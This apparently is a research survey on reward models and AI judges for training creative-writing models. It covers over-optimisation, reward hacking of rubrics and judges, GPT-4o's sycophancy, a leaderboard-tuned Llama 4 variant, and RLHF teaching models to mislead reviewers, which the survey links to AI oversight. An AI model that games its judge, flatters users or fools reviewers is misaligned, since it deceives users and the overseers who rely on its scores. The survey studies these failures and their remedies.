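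In one comparison, Li and colleagues used the same training algorithm with a pairwise judge and with a scalar model, and human readers preferred the writer trained with the pairwise judge 62.7% of the time. But their scalar model was hardly better than guessing, so the result mainly shows that an informative judge is more useful than an uninformative one. The scalar model may have been trained on too little data. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on over 43,000 pairs.

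A proper test would train two judges on the same comparisons, one that scores each draft separately and one that compares drafts in pairs. Each judge would then be used to train a copy of the same writing model with the same algorithm, and readers would compare the two copies' writing without knowing which copy produced which piece.

The choice of reference also affects whether the reward shows progress. When drafts compete only with one another, wins and losses tend to balance, so the average reward stays near zero however much the writer improves, and a developer needs a separate measurement to see progress. Fixed references like those in *Tournament Style RL* make progress visible, but they stop distinguishing between drafts once every draft beats the best reference. Jia and colleagues rejected references from earlier in training for a similar reason.

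### Scoring against a rubric

Instead of asking which draft is better overall, a developer can have a model check each criterion in a rubric. Li and colleagues count Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) among the methods of this kind. One way to combine the results is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

Here c is 1 if the draft meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a story's ending has a weight of 3, its characters 2 and its language 1. A draft with a good ending and consistent characters but stale language gets 5/6, or 0.83. One with a good ending and fresh language but inconsistent characters gets 4/6, or 0.67.

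The weights reflect somebody's taste, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, point out that the best way to combine criteria depends heavily on the prompt. Consistent characters matter more in a detective story than in a surreal one. One response is to write new criteria for each prompt, as Wei and colleagues' judge does. Ren, Pan and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine*, argue that writing reward models are trained too coarsely and propose a more fine-grained method, with a benchmark covering seven types of requirement.

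Motwani and colleagues combine a rubric with pairwise comparisons and introduce the criteria in stages during training. Their method needs no new human labels or stronger model, though people still had to write the criteria. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

A rubric rewards only what its author thought to include and the judge can recognise. It should work best for requirements such as following an outline or keeping to a requested length. It is less suited to qualities that people struggle to define. Even with a rubric, Park and Han's readers agreed little about creativity.

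Checking every draft against every criterion also requires more verdicts than comparing the drafts with one reference. With 16 drafts and 13 criteria, a judge has to give 208 verdicts on each prompt instead of 15.

### A critic that looks for one fault

Wu and colleagues reduce the amount of checking by training a critic to name the one criterion that a draft is most likely to fail. An outside procedure, called a validator, then checks only that criterion. The critic earns 1 if the draft fails, the writer earns 1 if it passes, and the other earns 0. The researchers train both on these results, so the critic keeps looking for new faults as the writer corrects old ones.

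The first experiment used short biographies. The model writes eight sentences about a person, the critic picks a claim it predicts is false, and an automatic fact-checker compares the claim with Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 438,949 checks, while the critic's method took 76,800. In a second experiment, on computer programs, the critic proposed test cases, and the method again did slightly better on average than the alternatives.

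The validator is essential. When Wu and colleagues gave the critic and writer random verdicts instead of the validator's, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. The critic also has to keep learning. With a fixed critic, the same model reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% it reached with a learning critic, but partly by stating fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic.

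Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories but haven't tested it on them. It could probably handle some faults in fiction, such as a dead character who speaks in a later chapter, because a program could confirm them by searching the text. Only readers could settle a complaint that a chapter is dull. If one reader spent eight minutes on a 2,000-word chapter to check each complaint, 76,800 checks would take 10,240 hours.

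Their formal goal is also a poor match for fiction, because it counts an output as correct only if it meets every criterion. That standard is reasonable for a program, which one bug can make useless, but readers can love a novel with a weak subplot. A writer trained to leave a critic nothing to complain about might learn to avoid risks that readers would enjoy.

### What the gains rest on

The methods differ in how much human data they need and in who decided that the writing had improved.

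| Method | Quality it captures | Human data for training | Who judged the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying authors (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | An author's style | The author's books | Trained and general readers |
| Next-chapter prediction (Gurung and Lapata) | How well a plan anticipates an author | 22 books and chapter summaries | People who work in creative writing |
| Pairwise judge (Jia and colleagues) | What raters preferred | About 10,000 writing comparisons | Reward models, and people on 166 prompts |
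| Pairwise judge (Li and colleagues) | What screenwriters and commercial models preferred | Over 4,000 comparisons and 5,000 novel excerpts | People on 300 prompts |
| Criteria for each prompt (Wei and colleagues) | What Reddit users and raters of greetings preferred | About 49,000 comparisons | Other models |
| Rubric with comparisons (Motwani and colleagues) | 13 written criteria | No new labels | Three professional annotators and another model |
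| Critic with validator (Wu and colleagues) | Accuracy of facts and programs | Reference sources and programming problems | Fact-checker and test cases |

There is good evidence from human readers that training with a pairwise judge improves a model's stories. In three experiments, by Jia, Li and Motwani and their respective colleagues, readers clearly preferred the trained models' stories to those the same models wrote before training. These results don't show that the trained models write well, because a weak model can improve a great deal without becoming good.

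Copying authors is the only method in the table whose output readers preferred to human writing, and it uses no judge. This doesn't show that training with a judge is worse, because Chakrabarty and colleagues started from a stronger model than most of the others did and compared its short passages with passages by people imitating someone else's style. A developer could also combine the two methods, as Li and colleagues did by training their model first on novels and then with a judge.

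## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please an imperfect judge?

A judge that is often wrong can still improve a writer, but too much training on its scores can undo the improvement. One model in Jia and colleagues' experiment ended up writing gibberish, and an automatic judge gave it the highest score in the comparison. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score from a judge without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure.

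Suppose a story improves as its author adds similes, up to three per page, and then gets worse. Let its quality be 6x − x², where x is the number of similes per page, and let the judge's score be x. If ordinary drafts have between zero and three similes per page, the judge ranks every pair correctly and would get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such drafts. But training that rewards the judge's score will push the model past three. At six similes per page, the judge's score is twice as high as at three, but the quality is zero, the same as with no similes.

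Random error in the judge's scores does less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score equal to true quality plus independent error. If both are normally distributed, then

expected rise in quality = rise in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of any rise in the score is real, so a higher score always means better writing on average. The best-of-n formula also assumes this kind of error, so it predicts that extra drafts never do harm. When quality falls as the score rises, the most likely reason is that the judge is systematically wrong about texts unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

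### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this effect takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the large model scored its answers.

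They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text the optimised model writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is than it was under the original model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. If d is its square root, the true score rises by about

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

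α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

The KL divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can write the curve in terms of the number of drafts. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 drafts gains 0.99, the best of 1,400 gains the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16. Someone choosing from a handful of drafts is therefore in little danger of passing the maximum. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula for the curve from results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

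Larger reward models and more labels both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the writing model mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true scores at almost the same divergence.

Developers can also train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits this method, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

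### Hacking a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether hacking persists when a rubric spells out what the judge should reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with one of two AI judges checking its answers against the rubrics. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading 2026 models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

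Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, weighted by importance, the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The rise alone doesn't show that the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors, because errors would also make up more of the new credits if real improvements ran out. But the medical model trained with the weaker judge also later got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

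The judges mistakenly gave credit for a two-part criterion when an answer met only one part, or for a required claim when the answer only mentioned a related topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

Applying the rubric correctly doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

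Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. The same is true of stories, where a criterion for sensory detail rewards adding it, and few rubrics would penalise every kind of excess. The evidence is for factual answers, though, and rests on AI judges and one training run per setting.

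A model can also exploit a score that adds up separate criteria. In the earlier example, where a story's ending had a weight of 3, its characters 2 and its language 1, a story with a terrible ending could still score 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. An alternative is to group criteria and give credit only when a draft meets every criterion in a group.

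### How good does the judge have to be?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the right answer, which Wang used to measure true accuracy. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first column of figures is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

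| Judge | Ranked correct above wrong | Wrong solutions accepted, before and late in training | Model's accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 54% → 91% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The best judge in the table ranked solutions correctly 87% of the time, far better than most AI judges do on fiction. It still ended up accepting more than half of the wrong solutions, and the model trained with it was no more accurate than before. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same procedure raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent but contained an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum.

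One theory is that hacking depends on how capable the judge is compared with the model it trains. Two comparisons Wang planned in advance went against this, but the study had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to settle the question. Judges that were more accurate at the start were generally fooled less, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less. But size was a poor predictor across families. When Wang trained an even smaller model, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% or 89% of wrong solutions, depending on the family.

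Limited evidence suggests that the judge's size matters for creative writing too. Wang cites a 2025 paper by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, which found that the size of the reward model made the most difference, even when the reward model was already much larger than the model doing the writing. A leading conference rejected the paper, so the finding needs confirmation.

### Which flaw does a model exploit first?

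A judge may have a serious blind spot that does no harm because the model never writes anything that falls into it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this idea to predict which flaw a model will exploit. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A flaw that appears in 4% of them, and that the judge accepts half the time, is rewarded about 5.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in only 1% of them, but that the judge accepts 90% of the time, is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first flaw should become dominant sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

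Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known kinds of empty or meaningless answer that some AI judges accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The untrained model almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. Across 36 training runs with seven judges, the model exploited a flaw in 12, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that flaw in only six of the 12.

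A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. All the exploitation in the study happened on hard problems. When most attempts at a problem fail, an empty answer that the judge accepts scores well above its group's average and so gets a large advantage.

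Blocking a flaw only delayed the problem. In two runs, the researchers added a rule against the flaw that had taken over, and the model exploited another flaw 10 or 20 steps later than before.

If exposure also matters for fiction, the habits to worry about are those a model already has and its judge already likes. Stock phrases are plausibly among them, since AI judges tend to overrate AI text. But Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on mathematics, with planted flaws. Researchers could run a similar test on prose by planting a bias in the judge's taste. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides an environment for doing this with rubrics.

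### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A similar problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

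In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company believed that its changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy.

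*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because it did well in A/B tests. In these tests, a small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI looks at measures such as their thumbs-up ratings and how much they use it. These measures capture much the same approval that training had rewarded, so the tests were unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval by flattery.

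OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help only if people tire of flattery.

### A model tuned for a leaderboard

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models. Its announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, advertised the score of "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

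Meta released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published over 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to AINews, several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the public version when LMArena tested it.

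In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had labelled the model experimental, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. Voters also preferred its answers, so it earned its place if the leaderboard is only meant to show which answers visitors like. But many people used the ranking to decide which model would be most useful for their own work. For that purpose, the rank of a model tuned to win votes is misleading, even if everyone knows which version was tested.

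### Approval as quality and approval as evidence

If an audience laughs at a joke, the joke is funny to that audience. A comedian who learns to get more laughs has become funnier to them without deceiving anyone. A reward model can be wrong about which jokes will get laughs, but the developer can check its predictions by telling the jokes to people.

Readers can be wrong to approve of a report on whether a drug is safe. Their approval is evidence that the report is sound, but the writer can win more approval either by improving the analysis or by hiding its weak points.

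Suppose half of a model's reports are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. They approve 60% of all reports, and 75% of those they approve are sound. Suppose the model is then trained on their approval until they approve 80% of the unsound reports too, while the share of its reports that are sound stays at half. The approval rate rises to 85%, but only 53% of approved reports are sound. Approval is now almost useless as a sign that a report is sound, yet someone who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved greatly.

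In 2024, Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's answers more convincing to people without making them more correct. Wang cites a 2026 study by Zhou that found the same pattern in school mathematics, where a judge passed more of a model's answers while the model's accuracy stayed flat. Wang's own results are similar. Both later experiments used AI judges, so they show that the pattern isn't limited to human judges, but they don't repeat the test on human readers.

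Many texts fall on either side of the distinction, depending on whose purpose we consider. A charity may care only about how much money its letter raises. A donor wants to know whether the charity will use the money well, and a moving letter is only weak evidence of that. Similarly, flattery may be enough for a user who wants cheering up, but not for one who asks whether to invest his savings in a business.

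This matters for AI oversight because developers hope to use models for work that people can't easily check, such as safety research, and rewarding reviewers' approval also rewards research that fools them. We would learn little about this danger from good results on jokes and stories, because their quality is just how the audience responds, so the audience can't be wrong about it.

### Remedies

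**Fresh labels.** A developer can stop from time to time, collect new human verdicts on the model's latest texts and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate what this might achieve with reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

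The refreshed labels therefore add βd log k. The formula also implies that ten stages would make the best achievable gain ten times as large. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues, who did not test the method, expect the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

New labels help when the reward model is wrong about what people like, but not when people are wrong about the text. Only the first problem exists for a joke. Reports can have both, and new labels from reviewers who can be misled would reward the model being trained for misleading them again.

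Collecting more comparisons at the outset has steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' kind of experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 25%. Their theory also implies that the number of drafts a developer can safely choose from grows in proportion to M.

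In the experiments by Gao, Mahmoud and Wang, stronger judges reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and Lyu and colleagues' results show that a judge can be both more accurate and easier to exploit. Letting the judge reason before it decides may only change the kind of hacking. Wang cites a 2026 study of tasks without checkable answers in which models easily hacked judges that didn't reason. Models trained with reasoning judges did well even with a separate, trusted judge, but partly because they produced text that fooled that judge too.

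**Mixed judges.** Using several judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. Wang found that few of the wrong solutions that fooled the smallest Qwen judge also fooled a Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did so more often. Zhou found that errors carried over between families of judges. According to the title of a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Since AI judges often make the same mistakes about writing, adding more of them may help less than adding a few human readers.

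A developer can vary the criteria instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

To limit optimisation, many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its original version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this helped no more than stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. It is hard to tell when to stop, because the training judge's score usually keeps rising.

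Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model absorbed the rubric, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Tracking the difference could help a developer avoid training too long, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

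**Debate.** When a judge's approval is only evidence of a text's quality, the judge may do better after hearing the case against the text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a training method in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The critic looks for the weak points that a persuasive writer would hide, so the judge only has to check them, as in Christiano's example of flawed code. This is promising for reports and arguments, where a critic can point to a false claim or a missing fact. It is less useful for jokes, where only the audience's response counts.

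## Whose taste does a trained model acquire?

Reward models usually learn from many people's comparisons, with no record of who made which. If one reader loves sad endings and another hates them, the model gives each story a single score anyway. The standard training method combines their tastes by a specific rule, which the developer may never have chosen.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when there is "hidden context", a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a reader's verdict but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who she is or how she understood the instructions.

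### The story that wins without a majority

Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Story | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B has the highest sum, so the learned score ranks B first.

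To see why, note that training adjusts the scores until each story's predicted wins match its wins in the data:

sum of σ(r_a − r_b) over the other stories b = Borda sum of story a

A higher score means more predicted wins, so the story with the most wins must get the highest score. Solving the equations for these three stories puts B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. No set of scores fits all three pairs, and these best-fitting scores predict that B will beat A in 58% of comparisons, when B actually wins 40%.

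The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any text any score, and readers who compare every pair equally often. The winner can depend on the last condition. If readers compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either one with C, the fitted scores would put A first. A would also come first if the data didn't include C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

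Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts as a known failure of the method. But B has a good claim to win, since no reader ranks it last and 40% rank A last. An editor who can print only one story might choose B for that reason, but a developer who trains on the comparisons gets B without having considered which story should win.

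Readers can also manipulate the result. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's sum would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know their ratings will shape a product might.

### How strongly readers feel

Suppose the 60% of readers who prefer story A to story B would give A 8 out of 10 and B 7. If the other 40% would give A 2 and B 9, B has the higher average, 7.8 to 5.6. If that 40% would instead give A 7 and B 8, A has the higher average, 7.6 to 7.4. Readers make the same choices in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which story has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages, even from unlimited comparisons.

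Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Comparisons rank texts in the same order as their average ratings if readers' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every text. That may be roughly true of two drafts that differ only in polish, but it is unlikely when one story is mildly pleasant and the other is an experimental one that some readers love and others can't finish.

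Asking readers for scores out of ten would capture some of the missing information, but readers use such scales differently, and a reader who exaggerates would gain influence.

### One score and many similar texts

A publisher could satisfy both groups by printing A and B. A language model rewarded for each draft separately scores highest by always writing the kind of story the reward model prefers, rather than alternating between the two. When a model keeps producing only a few of the many kinds of answer it could give, researchers call it mode collapse.

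In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

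These figures look less dramatic with a better point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their reference, which have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

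Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models, mostly newer ones, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a few requests, but dropped those answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

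Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. Reward models and AI judges tracked the average human rating less well on responses that divided the raters, and on responses of similar quality. Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with quality over a wide range of texts, the correlation falls to about 0.35 among texts whose quality varies half as much. Disagreement also makes an average of 25 ratings noisier. The finding still matters for training, because the judge has to rank a good writer's drafts, which may all be of similar quality.

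### Do readers reward the familiar?

According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, mode collapse would occur even with a perfect reward model, because people prefer familiar text. They write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log p

Here p is the probability of the text under a base model, one trained only to predict text, and α measures how strongly raters prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, they tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. This gave an estimated α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

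With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by β, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to p × e^(reward/β). Among equally good texts, this works out to

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β)

Suppose three equally good endings start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. A slight preference can therefore remove most of the variety when the penalty is weak. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text.

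The estimates may reflect a taste for clarity as well as for the familiar, because the more probable of two equally correct answers may often be the clearer one. The answers also weren't stories, and readers of fiction may value surprise more.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that preference training may not be the main reason trained models write less surprising stories. They followed two families of small models through each stage of training. Surprise per token, measured by an outside model, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. Nearly all of that drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Surprise did fall further after preference training when measured by each family's own final model, so that stage had some effect.

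When the same models acted as judges, training raised their preference for the more predictable of two stories by less than one percentage point. With only ten prompts, though, the true increase could be about five points for the pairs that differed most. A model's writing can evidently become narrower without a similar change in its taste.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be more or less varied than the texts they learned to imitate, depending on the model and the data.

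### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several responses along with the probability of each, and reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they asked for one response at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers at once worked about as well or better.

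Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. They didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select rare but good responses as training examples, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise directly. The last approach needs a judge that can recognise novelty, and small judges may not be able to. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked one trained model which of two texts was more creative, it chose a word-scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time.

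*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) presents DivLM, a method that trains a model to write varied stories without asking about creativity. The first stage trains a base model on 18 million tokens of books, then adds back 60% of the weight changes that originally taught it to follow instructions. In the second stage, the model writes ten stories for each prompt and is rewarded if they differ in genre, tone, style and names, but each story must first meet a minimum standard of quality.

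One study compared DivLM with DQO and DDPO, two methods that reward texts for having different embeddings. All three started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. People rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

| Version | Finished stories | Automatic diversity score | People's quality rating | People's diversity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 0.378 | – | – |
| DQO | 98.3% | 0.380 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
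| DDPO | 1.7% | 0.638 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 98.5% | 0.705 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DDPO's stories were varied but much lower in quality, since almost none had an ending, though its developers might have got better results than Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did. DivLM had a similar problem after training on books, which cut its share of finished stories to 11%, but the second stage of training fixed it.

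By the end, DivLM was only slightly worse than the original model at following the prompt. But the automatic checks cover basic requirements such as coherence and completeness, and people didn't rate the original's stories. So we don't know whether readers would prefer DivLM's stories or the original's.

The study also found that stories Reddit users wrote for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297 between their embeddings, compared with 0.125 for the original Llama and 0.226 for DivLM. Part of that gap is expected, because the human stories came from many authors and each model is more like a single author.

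Variety alone doesn't match stories to readers. If a model writes equal numbers of humorous, sad and neutral stories, a reader who wants humour gets it a third of the time.

### Predicting a spread of responses

A reward model can predict how much readers will differ about a text. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, one version of the model gives each text an average score μ and a spread s, and

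P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose two stories both have an average score of 1, but the first has a spread of 0.5 and the second a spread of 2. Against a poor story with an average of −1 and a spread of 0.5, the first would win 99.8% of comparisons and the second only 83%. The model can learn from these unexpected losses that the second story divides readers. A company that wants to upset nobody could then rank texts by the score they get from their least favourable readers, and a small magazine could look for stories that some readers will love.

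The researchers tested the idea on chatbot answers. Half of the comparisons came from raters who chose the more helpful answer and half from raters who chose the less harmful one, and the reward model had no information about which was which. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of comparison separately, so the method detected the mixture.

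They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which ranks answers by the bottom 1% of predicted scores, did so 13.4% of the time. It chose the more helpful answer with 66.2% accuracy, two points lower than the ordinary model.

Choosing texts by the ratings of their least favourable readers could make fiction bland, because it penalises anything divisive. A wide spread of ratings also doesn't show who will like a story, or whether readers have different tastes or were just careless. Measuring the spread directly takes many ratings. Jiang and colleagues needed 18,750 for 750 responses to only 50 requests.

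### A judge for each reader or group

The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticizes research on "preference learning" for predicting mass popularity and mostly dismissing individual taste as noise. The alternative is to give the reward model information about the reader, or to train a separate one for each group. In the example with three stories, a model that is told each reader's group can give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the 40% who prefer that, so everyone gets their favourite. Printing only B gives 40% of readers their favourite.

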